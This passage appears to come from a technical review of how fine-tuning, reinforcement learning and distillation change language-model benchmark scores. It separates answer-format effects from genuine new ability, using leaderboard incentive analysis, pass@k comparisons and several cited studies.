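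Shared training can also teach skills useful only for one benchmark. In *soft contamination*, fine-tuning on rewritten versions of benchmark problems raised scores on unseen problems from the same benchmark by up to 22 points, but the improvement did not usually extend to related benchmarks. Apparently, a model can learn the kinds of problems a particular test tends to contain, which goes beyond learning output format but isn't a general ability. An evaluator could check for this by testing the models on a second benchmark that wasn't part of the shared training.

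Wang and Heckel's method avoids some of these problems because it gives the model no worked solutions. The model learns only from its own responses and the answer to one easy problem. If that is enough to match models trained on thousands of labelled problems, most of those models' gains can't have depended on the labels. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning brought out abilities the base model already had.

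Rewarding a model's most common answer also makes the model more consistent, so a closed gap between the base and trained models isn't evidence that the gains were only a matter of format. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of its responses and spreads the rest over many wrong answers. Training on majority votes could raise its accuracy on that question to nearly 100%, even if it had put every answer in a box from the start. A model that has already been through reinforcement learning usually has less to gain from this, so the gap would close. To find out how much of the change comes from consistency, an evaluator could compare the most common answers of the two models before either receives the extra training.

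### What developers gain by preparing for a test

Shared training also changes what a developer can gain by preparing a model for a particular benchmark. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, analyse this as a game. The organiser of a leaderboard first decides how much training to give every model. Each developer then decides how much extra training to do for the benchmark, and receives

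payoff = R(rank) − c(e)

where R(rank) is the reward for the model's place on the leaderboard, e is the extra training and c(e) its cost. They assume that a more able model scores higher with the same amount of training, that training brings diminishing returns, and that a weaker model finds it no easier to catch up at higher scores.

The competition settles down if it reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer can do better by changing only its own decision. Chen and colleagues prove that this can happen only when nobody does any extra training, provided that ties don't favour the weaker model. The models then rank in order of ability. For this to be stable, every model below first place must satisfy

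c(eᵣ) ≥ Rᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ

Here eᵣ is the extra training that the model in place r needs to overtake the one above it, and the right-hand side is the additional reward for doing so. If eᵣ is less than that reward for even one model, there is no equilibrium.

For example, suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 4, and the developer of the second-place model can move ahead by spending 2 on extra training. Moving up is worth 6, so the developer does it. The developer of the better model then trains a little more to regain first place, and the two may keep adding training until the weaker model's developer can no longer profit. The weaker model's developer then saves money by doing no extra training, so the stronger model's developer can stop too, which gives the weaker model's developer a reason to start again. If shared training raises the cost of overtaking from 2 to 7, it exceeds the gain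 of 6, and neither developer has a reason to begin.

Training a model to write its answers in a format the extractor can parse is probably one of the easiest ways to outscore a competitor. If every model gets this training before the test, a developer gains nothing by doing it in advance.

Chen and colleagues estimated how shared training affects the ranking of five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. With no shared training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, or 24,000 examples, they estimated that it would take at least 384,668 extra steps. They got this figure by extending curves fitted to the first 3,000 steps to a point more than 100 times further on, without training a model for that long. The exact number is therefore unreliable, but the curves do become much flatter.

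In this simplified game, each model has a single level of ability, which the other developers know, and scores contain no random error. Chen and colleagues also warn that shared training may make it harder to distinguish what a model can do from how well it adapts during the evaluation. A leaderboard can use the method only for models it can train, which excludes some commercial ones, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

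## Gains that better formatting does not explain

A model learns an output format from very few examples, but its benchmark scores often keep rising for thousands more examples of SFT. Better formatting does not explain these later gains, because the model already marks its answers properly and stops after them.

### Mistakes that remain after 100 examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, looked at which mistakes disappear as the training set grows. They fine-tuned the base model Llama 3 8B on 100, 1,000 and about 7,500 GSM8K solutions. GPT-4o then labelled the wrong answers for faults in format, reasoning and arithmetic, and one answer could have several. Format errors dropped after the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set. Accuracy P grew with the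 number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Under this rule, every tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by the same factor. Scores on HumanEval+ followed the same pattern with up to 10,000 code examples.

GPT-4o judged format by the whole layout of the training solutions, which ask and answer a series of smaller questions before ending in a line such as "#### 72". Its labels are less certain than a count of the hash signs would be. The total number of mistakes correlated only slightly more strongly with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) than with format errors (r² = 0.93), and the comparison covers only four versions of the model.

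The same study compared two training sets of equal size. Llama 3 8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after SFT on the 1,000 general chat examples in LIMA, and 46.5% after SFT on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. Part of this 32-point gap may come from format, because the GSM8K solutions also taught the model to write four hash signs and the LIMA examples did not. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later tuned model from the same family, hardly ever used hash signs even when told to, so a strict extractor could have missed many correct answers from the LIMA version. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's responses 84.4% of the time when it compared the two models. Raghavendra and colleagues take this as a sign that judges reward a chatty style, but some of those responses may also have been correct answers that the scorer missed.

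Their clearest evidence that SFT can add something new comes from outside mathematics. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training data ended, and wrote questions that required the model to recall an event and then reason one step further. A version already fine-tuned on two-step questions answered 27% correctly, which rose to 55% after SFT on the events themselves. The model had not seen these facts before, so no prompt could have drawn them out without stating them.

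Researchers still disagree about whether SFT adds mathematical skill in the same way. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) discusses s1-32B, which matched OpenAI's o1-preview on reasoning tests after SFT on only 1,000 worked solutions. The paper argues that the model could already reason and that training taught it to write out its reasoning, which would mean that SFT elicited an existing skill. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' short programs for Olmo3 32B support this view. A newer base model may have less to learn from GSM8K examples than Llama 3 8B did.

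Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, found that the gains from fine-tuning depend on the difficulty of the problem. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was already tuned and so probably had little to gain from better formatting. They trained it on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that checks and revises its own steps. They sorted the 30 problems of AIME 2024 into four levels of difficulty.

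On the medium problems, accuracy rose from about 10% to about 90% after SFT on roughly 1,000 solutions. Solutions from any branch of mathematics worked about equally well, so the model was probably learning how to work through problems more than particular theorems. The jump follows partly from the definition of "medium", because Sun and colleagues had sorted the problems by how well several models did on them, including two fine-tuned on small sets of solutions. But their own training runs also reached about 90%.

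On the hard problems, models trained on about 1,000 solutions reached only about 25%. Accuracy then rose with the logarithm of the number of solutions and levelled off near 65%. The models struggled to get every step right. One hard problem breaks into four steps, and a model fine-tuned on 1,000 solutions got them right in 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of its attempts. If the steps fail independently, the model should solve the whole problem 32.8% of the time; it solved it in 3 of 8 attempts. More training might make the last step more reliable in a way that better formatting wouldn't.

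However, when given several attempts, models fine-tuned on these small datasets could solve as many AIME 2024 problems as DeepSeek-R1. Much of the benefit of more data may therefore be that models more consistently solve problems they can already solve in some attempts.

### Hundreds of attempts per problem

Pass@k with a large k can test whether a tuned model solves problems that its base model never does. A base model that solves a problem in 1% of its samples has a pass@1 of 1% on that problem, but a pass@256 of about 92%. If the base model catches up with the tuned model as k grows, training has mostly made existing solutions more common. The tuned model may be solving problems that the base model can't if it stays ahead even at large k.

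Most format faults also have little effect on pass@k when k is large. Suppose a base model solves a problem in half its samples but writes a readable answer in only a tenth of those. It scores 5% on that problem at k = 1 and more than 99% at k = 128. If a fine-tuned model's lead disappears at large k, it could therefore have come from format, elicitation or greater consistency, and pass@k alone can't separate them.

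*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model leads another at pass@1 but trails it at pass@256. The first model solves two problems 90% of the time and a third 0.3% of the time. The second solves each of the three 50% of the time. The first has higher average accuracy (60% against 50%) but a lower pass@256 (about 85% against almost exactly 100%).

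Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning. On math, they compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning without SFT. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128. Results on code were similar, though the starting models for those tests had already been tuned. They concluded that this kind of reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more often without giving it new ways to reason.

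They also checked whether the base models were only guessing by reading solutions to GSM8K problems that a base model had solved in fewer than 5% of its samples. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution with the right answer also had correct reasoning. On AIME 2024, this was true of 5 of the 6 problems they could judge. They checked few problems, but the results suggest that lucky guesses can't explain most of these rare successes.

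Reinforcement learning can strengthen only correct solutions that the model samples, so the model usually learns nothing from the hardest problems. Updates from easier problems can also make its rare correct solutions to hard problems even rarer. Kim and colleagues found 18 MATH-500 problems that a small base model had solved in 1 to 4 of 256 samples. After reinforcement learning, the model failed to solve 3 of them in any sample.

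### Disputes over the reinforcement learning result

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) argues that pass@k gives base models too much credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning. The paper proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts a solution only if the answer is correct and a language model judges the reasoning correct too. By this measure, a model trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than its base model at every K tested, up to 1,024.

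They also explain theoretically why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β, and let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning. On average, training then favours sound responses in proportion to (1 − p)(α − β) and disfavours unsound ones in proportion to p(α − β), so sound reasoning becomes more common even though the reward depends only on the answer.

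The measurement depends on a judge that can recognise bad reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested this by changing one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions, leaving the final answer alone. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the corrupted ones. Two larger judges also accepted the corrupted solutions about as often as the originals. The test solutions came from newer models, so the judge may have done better on the older base model's work, but its approval is still weak evidence that the reasoning was sound.

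Other studies accept pass@k as a measure but find different results. In *Beyond Pass@1* (2025), standard reinforcement learning raised scores on AIME problems at every k up to 1,024, but on MATH-500 the starting model overtook the trained one at large k. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during reinforcement learning and found that some unsolved ones became solvable. This gain was not visible in the average because the model stopped solving other problems. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a growing consensus that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent on problems it can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems slightly too hard for it.

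Unlike reinforcement learning, SFT can train a model on correct solutions that it would never have produced by itself. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) therefore argues that what SFT can add depends on where the example solutions come from.

### Training a model on its own varied solutions

Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, used SFT to make a model solve more code problems by training it only on its own solutions. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which was already tuned. The model wrote five solutions to each problem in a row. After the first, the prompt showed its earlier attempts and asked for a different approach. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on each solution paired with the problem alone, as if it had written each one independently. They didn't check whether the solutions were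 correct.

They compared this with ordinary SFT on five solutions per problem that the same model had written independently. The table gives percentages, estimated from 200 samples per problem:

| Benchmark | Pass@1, before | Pass@1, after varied SFT | Pass@100, before | Pass@100, after varied SFT | Change in pass@100 after ordinary SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7 | 73.5 | 85.1 | 96.0 | +0.7 |
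| MBPP+ | 66.5 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 87.4 | +1.8 |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 35.7 | 29.3 | 50.7 | 63.2 | −3.4 |

Across the three benchmarks, the starting model failed 600 problems in all 200 attempts. After the varied training, the model solved 244 of them at least once and failed only 37 that the starting model had solved. This difference is too large to be due to chance. The comparison with ordinary SFT also shows that the training solutions had to differ from one another. Training the model on its own answers would have reinforced its usual output format, but that wasn't enough.

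The gains also appeared on problems outside the training set. When Fithian and colleagues trained on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half, pass@100 on HumanEval+ rose from 88.8% to 95.6%, and scores on the other two benchmarks rose by 13 and 17 points.

Yet the model probably learned to vary its solutions more than it learned to program better. All its training solutions came from the starting model, which could already write them when shown its earlier attempts. Raising the starting model's sampling temperature to 2.6, with no training, achieved more than half of the improvement in pass@100 on HumanEval+, bringing it to 91.0%. Across nine tuned models, those whose solutions were most alike before training tended to gain the most, and the method did not help models whose solutions were already varied.

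Two hundred failures also don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If its true success rate were 1.5%, it would fail 200 times in a row about 5% of the time. Some problems may have been ambiguous, as some of the original MBPP tasks were. A model that always interprets such a task the same way will fail every time if the tests are based on a different interpretation, while a model that varies its interpretation may sometimes pass.

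A better test would give the starting model the 600 unsolved problems again, each time showing it its earlier attempts and asking for a new approach. Solving any of the 244 problems this way would count as elicitation. Fithian and colleagues leave open whether the variety is already in the model's weights or arises as the model reads its earlier attempts.

Ordinary SFT can instead reduce variety. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on GSM8K problems, with half of the solutions in ordinary language and half in Python. When each problem appeared with only one kind of solution, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k at large k rose and then fell sharply. When each problem appeared with both kinds, pass@k fell only slightly. The overall mix was the same in both cases, but in the first the model had learned to commit to one approach per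 problem.

The fine-tuned models could still produce many of the lost solutions. In a related experiment, Nguyen and colleagues recovered much of the lost pass@k by making the models start their answers with different tokens, chosen from the eight most likely. A drop or rise in pass@k after SFT doesn't prove that the model has lost or gained an ability.

The token limit on responses can matter even more than variety. In one test by Taşaltı and colleagues, raising the limit increased pass@64 by more than 50 points.

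### Solutions from a stronger model

Distillation offers better evidence of new ability. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed well above its base model at every k, unlike the models trained by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's distilled model also kept its lead when Wang and Heckel gave every model the same training before the test.

Kim and colleagues studied what a distilled model learns from its teacher. They compared the small base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two versions fine-tuned on solutions from stronger models. DeepSeek had trained the first on about 800,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1. Kim and colleagues trained the second on solutions from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, using only problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. They reasoned that this version could learn the teacher's style of reasoning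 without learning any new mathematics.

DeepSeek's version solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 256 samples, compared with 56.7% for the base model. The base model did no better with 512 samples. The researchers' own version raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 from 60% to 68%, but its lead over the base model disappeared when both had many samples per problem. It also failed to solve 7 of the 18 MATH-500 problems that the base model had rarely solved, while DeepSeek's version failed on only 2.

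Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only if it brings new knowledge. This may be right, but the two versions also differ in other ways. DeepSeek used 800,000 responses, while Kim and colleagues used at most 30,000, from a different teacher and without the hardest problems. The amount of training could explain part of the difference. The AIME result also depends on only four of the test's 30 problems.

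Another of their experiments separates the effect of format from the effect of better solutions. They fine-tuned the base model on its own correct solutions, all of which the scorer could parse, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. They then fine-tuned the base model on correct solutions from a version trained by reinforcement learning, and accuracy rose to 74.2%, almost the same as that version's own score. If the base model's main fault had been answers the scorer could not parse, training on its own parseable solutions should have helped much more. The solutions from the reinforcement-learning version must have contained something more useful than the right format, though this could have been a more effective way of using mathematics the base model had already learned.

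### Problems outside the training data

Hassid and colleagues argue that current post-training mainly fits models to behaviour and benchmarks that developers chose in advance. Testing a model on new problems can show whether a gain extends beyond one benchmark.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested their fine-tuned Llama 3 8B models on GSM1k, a newer set of problems in the style of GSM8K, and scores again rose with the amount of training data. Memorised test questions therefore can't explain the whole gain. The result doesn't rule out formatting as an explanation, though, because a model that has learned to write four hash signs before its answer will do so on GSM1k too.

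The distilled model's lead on AIME 2025 is better evidence. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, before the competition, so the training data can't have included its problems. Since the lead remained after 256 samples, occasional failures to box the answer are unlikely to explain it.

Distilled models can still perform below their ability on unfamiliar problems. Nguyen and colleagues gave some of them arithmetic in unusual number systems, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, where the answer is 12. The models tended to answer without checking their work. When they were made to begin with a word such as "Okay", they usually reasoned longer and more carefully, and their performance improved by up to 60%.

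In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on math alone helps with other subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on solutions from a larger Qwen model, using either the larger model's usual short answers or its long reasoning. They also trained the base model by reinforcement learning on the same problems, rewarding correct answers without providing worked solutions.

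| Benchmark | Base | SFT, short solutions | SFT, long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 77.2 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 13.0 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 48.7 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 23.5 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

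SFT on short solutions and SFT on long reasoning both taught the model to give a final answer, and presumably to mark it in the same way. Short solutions added almost 17 points on MATH-500 but less than 4 on AIME 2025, while long reasoning added almost 28 points on AIME 2025. Answer format can't explain the gap between them on AIME 2025.

The long solutions may still have brought out an ability the base model already had. Reinforcement learning reached about the same AIME score without any worked solutions, so it must have started from successes the model found by itself. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes measuring such starting points before training. If a base model has the component skills for a problem, reinforcement learning may teach it to combine them, but a model without those skills may first need SFT or more pre-training.

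The results on other subjects are harder to interpret. All three kinds of math training raised the planning score from about 11% to between 65% and 69%. The model is unlikely to have learned that much about planning from math problems, so most of this gain probably came from giving answers in a form the scorer could parse.

Format may also explain some of the losses. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score about 50%, but both models trained by SFT scored below 4%. Huan and colleagues attribute such declines to SFT making models forget general abilities, but a model that had only forgotten how to spot false statements would score much higher, so unreadable answers seem a more likely cause. The drop on LiveCodeBench could have either cause.
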